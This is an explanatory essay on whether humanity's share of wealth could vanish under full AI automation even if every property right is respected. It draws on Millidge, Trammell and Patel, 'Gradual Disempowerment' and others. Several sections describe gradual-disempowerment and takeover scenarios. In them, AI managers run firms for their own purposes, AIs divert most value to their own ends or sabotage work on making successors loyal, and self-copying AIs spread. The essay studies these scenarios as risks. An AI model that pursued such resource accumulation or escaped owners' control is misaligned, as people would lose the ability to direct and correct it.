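# Unowned frontier resources and the shrinking human share of wealth

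## What secure property does and does not guarantee

Secure property rights protect what a person owns, but not its share of the world's wealth, which can shrink to almost nothing while every title stays in force. Economists and AI researchers have considered this possibility because advanced AI could make the world economy grow much faster than it does now, and much of the new wealth might consist of machines, companies and resources that nobody owns today.

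Suppose a family's house, land and savings make up one billionth of the world's wealth. The world's economy and wealth then both grow a thousandfold. No thief or court takes the family's property, the bank honours its account, and the house and land would still sell for their original price. Yet the family now owns only one trillionth of the world's wealth. It still has its house, and it may live better, since a richer world probably has better medicine to sell. But if it wants a stretch of fine coast, which is in fixed supply, it must bid against people whose wealth has grown a thousandfold while its own has stayed the same.

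The exact figure depends on the price of land staying steady. Land could become much more expensive if solar panels and factories came to cover the Earth, and then a landowning family's share of wealth would shrink less, or not at all.

Something similar could happen to humanity as a whole. People now own practically everything that has an owner, either directly or through companies, governments and foundations. Suppose advanced AI arrives and everyone, including AI systems, respects all existing property rights, with no theft, confiscation, taxation or inflation eroding savings. Humans' share of the world's wealth could then shrink only if wealth they don't own grew faster than theirs. Would that share still become negligible, and would it matter?

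The assumption that property is secure is generous, and it separates this question from the better-known fear that AI systems will take what they want. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) describes both futures. In one, AI disregards human property rights and seizes all physical capital. In the other, AI respects those rights and both humans and AI systems accumulate capital, but the human economy's share still gradually vanishes because human brainwork becomes a negligible input compared with machine brainwork. This last step is more an expectation than a result, because the framework specifies production but deliberately leaves saving and markets open. A collapse in the importance of human work does not determine who owns the machines, since people who cannot earn a wage can still hold shares.

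The family's share of wealth can also fall without humanity's share falling, as when a human founder starts a company and grows rich. Humanity's share falls only when the new owner is not human, for instance an AI system that has legal personhood or controls assets through human front men (Growiec and colleagues mention both routes). The difference may matter little to the family. In the equations of Growiec and colleagues, gains have the same effect on inequality at home whether they flow to foreigners or to autonomous AI.

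### The terms, and the size of what nobody owns

A *wealth share* is the fraction of the world's wealth that a person or group owns. The family in the example holds a *fixed endowment*, meaning a holding that does not grow in quantity, such as a plot of land, a house or a sum of cash. If the family had sold the house and bought company shares, it would hold an *invested endowment*, meaning productive assets whose returns the owner can reinvest.

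Growth adds two kinds of wealth that nobody owns today. *Newly built capital* is machines, factories, computers and companies that do not exist yet and will have owners of their own. *Frontier resources* are useful things that already exist but have no owner yet, above all sunlight and matter beyond Earth.

Someone who owned the entire surface of the Earth would have no claim on the sunlight that misses it, which is nearly all of the Sun's output. The Sun emits about 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, according to the American atmospheric research consortium UCAR. The Earth catches about 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts, just under half a billionth of the total, and every farm, forest and rooftop solar panel runs on that fraction. Whether anybody could gather much of the rest is an engineering question.

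### Why the loss of wages matters

Most people today depend on work rather than on what they own. The United Nations' *Reduced inequalities*, part of its 2026 review of global development goals, put labour's share of world output at 52.6 percent in 2025, down from 53.0 percent in 2015. It also reported that 3.6 billion workers, along with their families, live on labour income.

Labour is an endowment that nobody can accumulate, since everyone has exactly one brain, as Growiec and colleagues put it. Its quantity is fixed, like that of land, yet wages have risen with the economy because machines have needed people to work with them. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a 2025 essay by the economist Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, uses hammers as an example. A worker has only two hands, so a third hammer adds little, and when the rich accumulate hammers, the return on each hammer falls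 and the value of hands rises. People born without property have therefore started adult life with an asset whose value kept pace with growth, and could save part of their wages. Each generation of workers has acquired capital this way, including the children of people who lost or squandered everything.

*Full automation* would break that link. The term means that machines can do every job, so output no longer depends on human labour. Trammell gives two conditions for it: automating every good and service, or a close substitute, is technically feasible, and capital is abundant. People may still work, and their wages may be very high in absolute terms. But extra robots can produce without extra workers, so wages no longer rise in proportion to the number of robots. If a wage doubles while the economy grows a thousandfold, it buys more than before, but its share of total output falls to one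 five-hundredth of what it was.

In the model of Growiec and colleagues, the share of income going to human work tends to zero once AI can do all essential tasks. The share going to AI software also tends to zero, because software can spread to whatever hardware exists. Hardware therefore becomes scarce, and income goes to the owners of computers and robots.

Workers also matter to growth as savers. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) observe that part of the money for automation comes out of wages, so automating too fast can undermine its own funding. Automation stops needing that money at a point they call "automation breakaway", when the saving generated by physical capital and by artificial labour (AI that does the work of people, but which an owner can buy and multiply like a machine) covers all the investment that further automation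 requires. An investor who expects this may begin to reduce automation's reliance on workers' savings early, while those savings are still useful.

The paper gives no date for breakaway, and its model takes the fraction saved out of each kind of income as given. Breakaway need not lower pay. If human and artificial labour substitute for each other only weakly, more artificial labour raises labour income. The concern for the human share of wealth is that growth after breakaway can continue whether or not workers invest, and those who do not invest do not acquire a stake.

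Some economists doubt that labour's share will fall at all. In a June 2026 conversation hosted by Patel, Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind, pointed out that wages have taken around 60 percent of income through two centuries of automation. That figure is rougher than the United Nations' but covers a much longer span. Imas thinks people may keep paying for the human part of a service, such as a doctor delivering a diagnosis in person, after machines do everything else. Imas described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They valued a human-made print far above an AI-made one when only one copy existed. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print dropped a lot, while the price of the AI-made print did not move. Trammell replied that a Mongolian of the distant past might have guessed that people would pay for singers once food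 and transport were plentiful. That guess would have been wrong, because people found many other things to want. Trammell added that the outcome could go either way.

Even if Imas is right about human customers, this helps the human share less than it seems to. In the same conversation, Patel worried that people would pay one another for coffee and concerts but also buy from the automated economy, while machines would not want a human barista. Money would then flow from people to the automated economy, and little would return. Wages for such work can spread wealth among people, which could matter enormously to someone who owns nothing. But the work brings in wealth from the automated economy only if non-human owners also want it, and Imas saw no reason to expect that of a fully autonomous AI.

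So under full automation the human share has to come from what people own, and most people own very little. The World Inequality Lab's *World Inequality Report 2026* finds that the richest tenth of people hold three quarters of the world's wealth and the poorest half hold 2 percent. Humanity as a whole could therefore keep its share with almost no benefit to the poorest four billion people.

### How a share falls when nobody takes anything

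If the world economy grows by 10 percent a year, a holding that grows more slowly loses share. This can happen in three ways even when every property title remains intact.

The asset may grow more slowly than the economy. A house is the standard example, and it matters because real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell calls a cheap house almost uniquely ill-suited to profit from automation. It plays no part in making computers, robots or energy, and the very rich will not compete to buy it. The land underneath is seldom worth much. The price of a median American house, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of that price pays for an ageing building or for being near other people, and Trammell expects both to matter less. The house will still provide shelter even if its value lags.

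An owner may also spend part of the return. If someone's shares earn 10 percent and they live on three points of that, their holding grows by 7 percent. Today a salary often covers living expenses while investments compound untouched. Without wages, those expenses have to come out of the investments, and they use up a far larger share of a small portfolio than of a large one. Families have always occasionally spent their fortunes, but their descendants could work for a living. Trammell argues that in a fully automated world, neither the spender nor the heirs could realistically earn the money back.

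New wealth may also arise outside an owner's holdings, even if the owner makes no mistakes. An investor might own a share of every asset now on sale and reinvest all the returns. But a company founded next year belongs at first to its founders and early backers, and a solar collector in space presumably belongs to whoever builds it. If the economy grows by ten percent and such new assets account for two points of that growth, the investor's holdings grow by eight percent. The homeowner could have avoided falling behind by selling the house and buying something better, but this investor already owns part of everything on sale and can keep up only by investing in new ventures as they form, on terms as good as the founders'.

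This third route is the most contested because of frontier resources and newly built capital. People can deal with a slow-growing asset or a spending habit through thrift and good advice, at least if they own enough to begin with. Whether present owners can acquire new wealth on equal terms depends on how new firms raise money and on who may claim resources beyond Earth.

Writers hold three main views. The AI researcher Beren (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that the human share will vanish even if humanity starts with all the capital and everything stays peaceful, because new entrants capture part of the gains in every round of growth. Others think that invested owners will keep pace. Trammell expects nearly everything to end up with those who are richest at the transition, save the most and invest for the long run, while the Astral Codex Ten post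 *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* relays an argument that everyone's capital would grow at the same rate, which would keep today's proportions fixed. The third view is that people can be rich even if their share vanishes, and Beren also finds it plausible that almost everyone will live in great abundance while the human share of the economy shrinks toward zero.

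## The view that the human share will dwindle to almost nothing

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, written by Beren Millidge in May 2024, disputes the view that as AI gradually takes over the work, humanity will live comfortably as a class of rentiers, people who live off what they own. Millidge objects that an earlier class of rentiers lost its position. Until the Industrial Revolution, small groups of landowners held most of the capital in almost every society and ran its politics. Industry needed enormous investment in factories, canals and railways, so the people who already had capital should have benefited most. Yet within a century or two they were minor players, and in many countries they lost their position peacefully.

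One reader on the forum LessWrong, where Millidge later reposted the essay, objected to the comparison, saying that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the families that survived as nobles and leaves out the much larger landowning class around them. War, revolution and land reform also destroyed many old fortunes, and we can learn little from those cases about a world where property is secure. The essay's argument doesn't depend on resolving this dispute, though, because Millidge also gives five reasons why owners can lose ground, and each could apply again.

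### Five ways to lose ground and keep your property

Before industry, capital mostly meant farmland, which varied in quality only within a narrow and familiar range. Trade was a small and much riskier part of the economy. Factories and railways were new kinds of capital, with returns that varied a lot but were often far higher, and a manufacturer could build a second factory more easily than a landowner could create a second estate. This allowed people who started with much less to overtake the landowners. Millidge expects AI to bring new kinds of capital too, such as computing power, AI systems and perhaps whole artificial minds, along with others that are hard to predict. Someone who owns most of today's capital may not own most of the new kinds. Old wealth can even be a handicap, since switching is costly and outsiders find the new assets hard to judge.

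The natural remedy is to own a little of everything, as an index fund does with listed companies. The landowners might have kept their position if they had mortgaged their estates and bought a share of every industrial venture. Millidge doubts that anybody can own a little of everything during an upheaval, because most of the growth then happens in a few sectors, often in firms that didn't exist when the investor bought the index. A fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, mainly holds firms that have already succeeded. Some venture capital funds and startup accelerators hold a wider sample of new firms, but an ordinary saver can perhaps invest in them only through a pension fund, with middlemen charging fees at every step.

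Some of the best new firms may not want the saver's money. Many industrialists began with a small loan for one factory or mine and paid for the next out of the profits. Successful websites later needed so little capital that their founders kept unusually large stakes. The founder of such a firm has no reason to sell a share, even to an investor who would pay a fair price.

Suppose instead that newcomers do need capital and the existing owners have all of it. The owners could keep all the gains only by charging each newcomer the most that newcomer would pay, which economists call perfect price discrimination. Millidge thinks feudal landlords came close. They knew what a field yielded, and their tenants were much alike and had few alternatives, so landlords could take almost everything a tenant produced beyond a bare living. It was harder to work out the most a manufacturer would pay. If a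 field could earn £100 a year as farmland or £1,000 as the site of a mill, a landowner who knew farming but not milling might be happy with £150 in rent, leaving the mill owner £850. Competition between landowners would push the rent lower still, but even a cartel of all the country's landowners would have to guess what the mill was worth.

The £850 is an example of *leakage*, the part of new wealth that goes to newcomers even though it was made with existing owners' capital. In Millidge's scenario, AI agents replace the mill owner. Humans might own all the capital at first, but they would be lending it to agents that understood the new economy better than they did. The agents would keep the difference between what the capital was worth to them and what its owners knew to charge.

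Even a small loss to newcomers matters if growth continues. Newcomers who capture 1 percent of the gains are among the owners when the next round of growth begins, so the original owners' share falls a little more in every round. Millidge guesses, without giving data, that existing owners today capture less than half of the value from new growth. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. It probably also makes capital scarce, at least for a while, so people who invest well could earn superb returns even as their share of the total falls. Growth reduces the original owners' share only because imperfect indexing and pricing let newcomers capture some of the gains. If the original owners captured all of the gains, they would still own the whole economy after it grew a millionfold.

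Millidge's last mechanism is shareholders' weak control over the companies they own. Managers run a company, know far more about it than its shareholders and care more about what happens to it. An investor who owns a tiny piece of every company has little reason to study any one of them. Millidge argues that in practice, ownership mostly lets investors prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would weaken shareholders' control further, because they could think faster than shareholders and coordinate better with one another. The legal scholar Kolt (2026) analyses AI agents with the tools that economists and lawyers use for human agents, and finds the same kinds of problems: the agent has information its principal lacks, has discretion over how to act, and may not be loyal. Kolt also argues that conventional solutions to these problems have limits when the agent is an AI.

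### Why the newcomers have to be AIs

The landowners' share of wealth shrank as other people's grew, so humanity's share never fell. New kinds of capital, poor indexing, bad pricing and rapid growth help explain how old owners fall behind new ones, but they reduce the human share only if the new owners are AI systems.

An AI manager could run a company for its own purposes even if humans held every share. The human share of wealth would then look the same on paper, but the shareholders would get less from it. Millidge thinks the practical point of no return could come this way, long before AIs owned more than humans.

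In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson describes one way an AI could come to own wealth. An AI that uses real resources has to be worth paying for, and under some legal and market arrangements it could save and invest part of its pay. If AIs were more useful than people, they could eventually control most capital collectively. Under today's arrangements, however, customers pay the company that operates the AI, and the AI accumulates nothing.

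Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if people stop earning wages, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition doesn't obviously change that. An owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible and never check on it again, and the business is no less competitive for having a human owner.

Davidson adds that AIs might save very little even if they did earn wages. Companies could build more computers and run more copies of an AI worker, and competition between the copies would drive their pay down towards the cost of running them. The AIs would spend everything they earned on renting computers. A commenter objected that this reasoning would also prove that corporations can never grow, since competition should eliminate their profits too. Some firms do earn more than they spend, invest the difference and gain a lasting advantage from their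 size. Davidson accepted that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to the limit, though they might come close. That may not be enough to defeat Millidge's argument, because even a small surplus would compound if AIs kept and reinvested it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, goes further in *Dos Capital* (2026), a response to Trammell and Patel's essay. Mowshowitz complains that Trammell and Patel assume, without saying so, that humans will go on holding most of the capital, and finds it funny that they consider charitable trusts, but not AIs, as a growing pool of wealth. Mowshowitz argues that AIs would be the best investors in the world the essay describes, so if they may own what they earn, they will end up with all the capital, even if the law protects everything humans own.

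A ban on AI property would stop this, but Mowshowitz thinks it would also make it very hard for AIs to operate and trade. Guive Assadi, whom Mowshowitz cites, suggests another reason to let AIs own property, which is that it would give them a stake in the legal system.

Mowshowitz's conclusion requires more than AIs having the right to own property, however. If AI and human owners earned the same return and reinvested the same fraction of it, their shares of wealth would never change. AIs might reinvest more, since they have no families to feed. They would also earn more than people who chose their own investments, but people could have AIs invest for them. Mowshowitz expects the best returns to go to AIs instructed, directly or indirectly, to seek them, and a human could give those instructions and keep the proceeds.

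### Owning wealth without directing it

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) relies less on legal title and starts from the observation that the economy serves people largely because it depends on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, so people steer production by deciding what to buy. When they lose their wages, they lose much of that influence.

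Decisions would move to AI as well. A company that requires human approval for every investment or choice of supplier would fall behind rivals that let AI decide, and investors would prefer the rivals. People would also have less reason to learn a trade that AI may soon take over, which would speed up the replacement. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close supervision could preserve much human influence, because the work would be too fast and complicated for people to follow.

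"Gradual Disempowerment" describes two possible results. In "relative disempowerment", people stay rich in absolute terms, perhaps through their shares, while AI systems control a growing part of all resources. The change might be easy to miss because GDP would be rising quickly. By the end, almost all economic activity could consist of building computers and running calculations that serve no human purpose. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to meet basic needs. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and producers stop making goods that only humans want. Entertainment might still be very cheap, since AI thinking would cost little, but food might not be.

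The paper says little about how AIs would come to control all these resources. It notes that some might effectively own themselves, but Davidson found little explanation of why they would own capital, and thought the human share could just as well stay constant. In the discussion under Davidson's essay, Kulveit replied with the example of Britain's tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. It descends from bodies that collected customs for the king in about the thirteenth century, when the king had a good deal of say over the money and could spend it. The office still collects in the king's name, but the king no longer decides what happens to the revenue. Kulveit suggests that human shareholders might likewise collect their income in name only.

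Another commenter objected that the British monarchy was a poor example of power slipping away unnoticed, because kings gave up their powers after one was beheaded, another was deposed and the American colonies broke away. That is a fair objection to the history, but a gap between receiving money and directing it can arise without a revolution, as it does to some extent for anyone with a workplace pension.

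*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh, arguing that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose their power. If the upheaval slowed the economy, dilution would slow too.

### If everyone's AI is loyal

A reader of Millidge's essay on LessWrong accepted much of the argument but thought it depended on AI being hard to align, meaning hard to make reliably pursue what its owner wants. The reader argued that if aligned AIs are as capable and as cheap as any others, humans would probably keep most of the capital as long as nobody resorted to violence, even if other AIs were free to pursue their own goals.

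Suppose the landowners had held 90 percent of the capital, and 90 percent of the industrialists and workers had been completely devoted to making them richer. The industrialists would have founded new firms on the landowners' behalf. Somebody on the landowners' side would have known what a mill site was worth, and the managers of their companies would have had no private aims. Most of Millidge's mechanisms would lose their force, because the people who came out ahead in each round would give their winnings to the landowners.

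AI safety researchers call a general version of this idea the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that humans with the same resources and equally good AI helpers can copy whatever an independent AI does to gain influence. If humans hold 99 percent of all resources and the independent AI holds 1 percent, the humans can split into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If each group follows the AI's strategy, together they should expect to finish with about 99 percent. The argument that Astral Codex Ten relays, in which everybody's wealth grows at the same rate, depends on the similar premise that everybody has an AI investment adviser of about the same quality.

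This reply is strong, and it is right about the most important point, that human owners don't have to outsmart AI if they can employ it. But it depends on the AI being "aligned", and it isn't obvious with whom. In the exchange with Davidson, Kulveit said that gradual disempowerment could happen even if AIs did what their developers wanted and handled conflicts between those wants tolerably well. Kulveit expects an AI that works for an institution to serve the institution, which isn't the same as serving the humans nominally in charge of it. A company's AI might faithfully make the company bigger for decades without making its shareholders any better off. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin in an August 2025 interview that people could lose control even if every AI did exactly what it was told.

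Davidson was unpersuaded, because venture capitalists already invest other people's money and AI advisers could do the same. Davidson thought only fairly egregious misalignment would make that fail.

The time and speed lost to alignment could also undermine the reply. Suppose a loyal AI is slower than a disloyal one, or that it takes a year of testing to tell them apart. A careless owner who skips the testing can start growing their wealth a year before a careful one. Another researcher who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* told Davidson that the real worry was that competition might stop companies from aligning AI even if researchers knew how. The human share would then shrink because people kept choosing faster AI when they could have had loyal AI.

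In the most pessimistic version Davidson could construct, people can compete only by using AIs that divert more than 99 percent of the value to the AIs' own ends. Davidson doubts that AIs would stay only partly loyal, because millions of reasonably well-aligned AIs could work on making their successors more loyal. If they sabotaged that work instead, the problem would be the more familiar one of power-seeking AI.

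An AI that owns itself and holds 1 percent of the world's wealth should stay at around 1 percent if human owners have equally good agents. But wealth may pass from humans to AIs much more easily than it comes back. A human can pay an AI, free it or leave it an estate. To get the wealth back, humans would have to sell the AI something it wants, and under full automation they would have little to offer except the assets they already own. Secure property rights protect these transfers like any others, so the human share can fall without any human losing wealth involuntarily. The same co-author expects some people to accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and their AI then inherits everything. Davidson imagines a culture in which people see nothing wrong with their AIs spending resources on projects of no human value.

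Even loyal and brilliant AI advisers can't buy investments that aren't open to their clients. One commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advice. Another replied that the same rules exclude AIs at least as firmly, so the rules mainly help people with access get ahead of people without it. That seems right, and such rules limit what loyal AI can do for anyone who starts with nothing.

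### What Millidge recommends

Millidge argues that humanity should keep a monopoly on long-term planning and should not create populations of AIs that act on their own behalf and can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. Millidge sees little danger in an agent that automates a business process or organises an event, as long as it works on short tasks for human purposes.

The remedy is meant to keep humans from losing control over the far future, rather than from becoming poor. Someone with a modest fortune and a country house today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago, and Millidge thinks the heirs of human wealth could be in a similar position. They might have immersive virtual worlds and no longer age. Their share would also take decades to centuries to decline, because machines and power plants take time to build. Millidge expects that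 even under optimistic assumptions, a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun, would take centuries. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has replied that losing control over the far future peacefully need not be bad.

Millidge thought in 2024 that the remedy would be fairly cheap, because companies had little direct reason to build agents with independent long-term goals. Regulators could require human approval or audits, and Millidge noted that regulation had already held back nuclear power and genetic engineering. A LessWrong reader disagreed, arguing that an employee who can pursue a long-term goal is worth more than one who can't. The market has since moved toward more capable agents of this kind. Kolt describes agents that navigate the internet on their own and increasingly work as personal assistants and virtual coworkers. They still work for their users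 and don't own the proceeds, so they are not what Millidge wants to forbid. But Millidge also warned that independent AI might arrive through gradual increases in autonomy, each of which makes commercial sense.

Millidge also did not expect the ban to hold forever. A researcher, a hostile group or economic pressure would eventually produce AIs that stopped serving humans. Those that copied themselves best would spread, a process Millidge compares to cancer, and loyal AIs would have to help humans contain them. The ban is meant to buy time until people can upload their minds to computers, merge with AI and compete on equal terms. It would then be unclear whose wealth to count as human.

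## The view that people who own capital will keep pace

In Millidge's account, old owners lose ground because newcomers found the new firms. Trammell and Patel agree that this happens today. When a startup grows very fast, much of the gain goes to its founders and early employees, so the biggest new fortunes don't go entirely to people who were already rich. Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once AI founds the companies. An AI entrepreneur would be capital that somebody owns and can leave to their children, so its earnings would go to its owner.

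*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, revisits an argument the economist Thomas Piketty made in 2013. Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, inequality grows from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In a summary posted with the essay in December 2025, Patel predicted that the heirs of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would probably control every galaxy. Wealth would then be extremely unequal, but it would still belong to humans.

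### Why accumulating machines used to limit itself

Suppose a few families own every oasis in a desert. Any one family can raise its income by digging a new well, which slightly lowers the price of water for the rest. If they all dig until the desert becomes a swamp, they have far more water to sell, but the price falls by even more. Their combined income therefore falls, and the benefit goes to everybody who drinks the water.

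Trammell and Patel use this example to explain why saving by the rich hasn't produced ever-growing inequality so far. An extra machine, like a worker's third hammer, earns less than the one before. Whether owners' income still grows relative to workers' depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines when their relative prices change. At an elasticity of one half, doubling the number of machines per worker cuts the return on each machine, relative to the wage, to a quarter. Owners have twice as many machines, so their income halves relative to workers'. At an elasticity of two, the relative return falls by only about 30 percent, so owners' income rises by about 40 percent relative to workers'.

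Most evidence puts the elasticity below one. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong support for low substitutability in the United States. The economist Albrecht (2026) agrees in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, an otherwise critical reply. Capital's share of income in rich countries has also stayed between about 20 and 40 percent, though it recently reached 44 percent in American business outside farming. If machines had been good substitutes for workers, that stability would be a coincidence.

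Full automation removes the limit because new machines no longer need additional workers. If robots can operate, repair and build other robots, the millionth robot is about as useful as the thousandth, at least until land or energy runs short. Owners can then keep accumulating capital without driving down their returns.

### A model in which shares stay constant

The simplest model of such an economy is Y = A × K, where Y is total yearly output, A is yearly output per unit of capital and K is the amount of capital. If a fraction δ of capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year, an owner's return is A − δ.

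An owner who spends a fraction c of their wealth each year and reinvests everything else has a holding that grows at A − δ − c. If owners as a whole spend a fraction c̄ of all wealth, the world's capital grows at A − δ − c̄. The owner's share of wealth changes at the difference between the two rates:

growth rate of the owner's share = c̄ − c

A and δ cancel out, so an owner who spends the average fraction keeps the same share whether the economy grows by 2 percent a year or by 200 percent.

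Suppose A is 40 percent and δ is 10 percent, so that capital earns 30 percent a year, compounded continuously. If owners on average spend 5 percent of their wealth each year, the economy grows at 25 percent. The wealth of someone who spends 7 percent grows at 23 percent, so their share shrinks by 2 percent a year and halves in about 35 years. Over that time, their wealth grows about three-thousandfold. If A were 80 percent, their wealth would grow much faster, but their share would still halve in about 35 years.

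This result depends on people spending a fixed fraction of their wealth. If they spend a fixed fraction of their income instead, fast growth increases the differences in how quickly their wealth grows. At a 30 percent return, the wealth of an owner who reinvests 80 percent of their income grows at 24 percent, against 27 percent for one who reinvests 90 percent. At a 70 percent return, the rates are 56 and 63 percent, so the gap widens from three percentage points to seven.

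Average spending also falls toward that of thrifty owners as they come to hold more of the wealth, so someone who never changes their habits may keep pace at first but fall behind later.

For people with little capital and no wage, the cost of living matters more than any of this. Suppose someone needs $20,000 a year. At a 30 percent return, $100,000 in shares earns $30,000, which leaves $10,000 to reinvest. If their costs stay the same, they will soon spend a smaller fraction of their wealth than the average owner does, and their share of total wealth will grow. Someone who starts with $50,000 earns only $15,000 and has to sell shares every year until none are left. Anyone who starts with less than the cost of living divided by the return, about $67,000 here, eventually loses everything, even without making a bad investment.

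The model assumes that every owner can put their savings into the newest machines on the same terms. Millidge disputes this. Trammell and Patel don't fully believe it either, because fast-growing private firms are often open only to large investors.

### Why the most patient may end up with everything

The mathematician Frank Ramsey ended a 1928 paper on saving with the conjecture that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for households that live forever, earn wages and cannot borrow.

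The households differ in impatience, meaning the yearly return they require to put off spending. Suppose one household requires 3 percent and the rest require 5 percent. While capital earns more than 5 percent, every household has a reason to save. Becker's economy still needs workers, so the return falls as capital accumulates. Once it drops below 5 percent, the impatient households prefer to spend their capital, but the patient one keeps saving until the return reaches 3 percent. In the only steady state with any capital, the patient household owns all of it and the others spend exactly what they earn in wages. Hayashi (2020) notes that this result doesn't depend on how much each household earned or owned at the start.

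Economists took longer to work out whether an economy would reach the point where the most patient household owns all the capital. Becker divided time into separate periods. In models of that kind, economists later found examples where impatient households never run out of capital for good, and one where the most patient household keeps running out. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, let time run continuously, as Ramsey had done, and proved that the most patient household then always owns all the capital from some finite time onward.

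Under full automation, impatient households would lose share in a different way. The return on capital doesn't fall, so a household that requires a 5 percent return may keep earning 30 percent and getting richer, but more slowly than a household that requires 3 percent. Under the standard assumption that each doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, owners without wages spend a fraction of their wealth each year equal to their rate of impatience, which is 5 percent for the first household and 3 percent for the second. The first household's wealth therefore grows about 2 percentage points a year more slowly, so its share of total wealth falls toward zero even though its wealth grows without limit.

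Death can keep the most patient people from ending up with all the wealth. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998) studied a model in which some people die in each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random. Patient people are richer on average, but they don't own everything. Bouché and Pakhnin (2025), in *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, studied an economy that people keep joining without any wealth. The most patient may still own all the capital, but in some cases less patient people also own some. But those newcomers have wages to save from, and under full automation they would mostly have none. And if people stop dying, or find ways to bind their heirs, fortunes will no longer pass to people with random levels of patience.

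### Who inherits the future

Trammell and Patel expect future wealth to belong to people who start out very rich, save most of their returns, take the right amount of risk, and can commit themselves and their heirs to carrying on.

Starting wealth matters because larger investors tend to earn higher returns. Investigating a private company costs about the same whether an investor puts in a thousand dollars or a billion. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with endowment size. AI may make individual talent for investing irrelevant, but richer people could still buy more AI advice.

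The right amount of risk is roughly what the Kelly rule prescribes. The rule gives the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of an investor's wealth, and therefore its long-run growth rate. For example, if a bet wins 60 percent of the time and either doubles the stake or loses it, an investor who stakes everything in each round has the highest average outcome but goes bankrupt at the first loss. Under the Kelly rule, they stake 20 percent of their wealth, which then grows by about 2 percent per round in the long run. Staking 5 percent gives growth of about 0.9 percent, and staking 40 percent slowly loses money, even though the odds are favourable.

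If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, people who approximately follow this rule will almost certainly own nearly everything over time. A cautious person may still reasonably prefer slower, safer growth. An investor who owns a slice of every asset earns the average return, so they won't fall behind people who follow the rule. For someone who isn't rich but wants a large share of the future, Trammell and Patel recommend taking unusually high risks now, though they add that this person will probably go bust.

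Commitment to saving matters because one generation of heavy spenders can undo centuries of it. Wealthy families already use trusts that pay their descendants without letting them spend the capital quickly, and Trammell and Patel expect more of this. Charitable foundations might also do very well. American law generally requires them to spend 5 percent of their assets each year, but a foundation that earned 30 percent and spent only the minimum would grow by about 25 percent a year.

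Countries with little capital, like people without wages, would find it much harder to catch up. Poor countries have grown faster on average than rich ones for about 75 years because they had plenty of workers who became far more productive with imported machines and methods. When machines no longer need workers, a country's income per person will depend mainly on how much capital it started with.

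### How unequal the starting point is

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everybody has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel estimate it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for American wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of the shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 percent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42 percent owned no shares in 2022.

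If everyone's wealth were in the same index fund, full automation would raise the Gini coefficient for income to about 0.75, because income would come almost entirely from wealth. The highest figure on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. But poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in houses, which Trammell and Patel expect to do badly as investments, so they suggest the coefficient might be closer to 0.95. That estimate doesn't include the further widening over time as rich people save more and earn better returns.

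Their remedy is a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated across the world. The thought experiment excludes such a tax because it assumes that nobody takes anything from an owner. Even giving everybody the same amount of capital would not keep wealth equal for long, since in the simple model equal holdings become unequal as soon as people spend different fractions of them. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, discuss schemes in which the government gives each citizen shares, and note that it might restrict sales of those shares.

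### The version in which nothing changes

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, considers a simpler possibility, in which AI founds all the companies, equally good AI advisers earn everybody the same return, and the distribution of wealth on the day of the transition lasts forever. Wealth could still shift sharply in the years just before the transition, with owners of AI companies becoming enormously rich.

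Alexander was responding to an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*. Its author later added that the main worry was that society would have less reason to care about people once it no longer needed their work, and that inequality between people was secondary.

In the simple model, the distribution freezes only if everyone earns the same return and spends the same fraction of their wealth. Trammell and Patel think neither condition will hold. Alexander also doubts that the distribution would freeze, because fortunes can be divided among heirs. If a billionaire has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild inherits a sixteenth of the fortune. Artificial wombs and robot nannies might allow a rich person to have thousands of children. Alexander doesn't expect this to make wealth equal, because some rich people would still keep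 their fortunes together.

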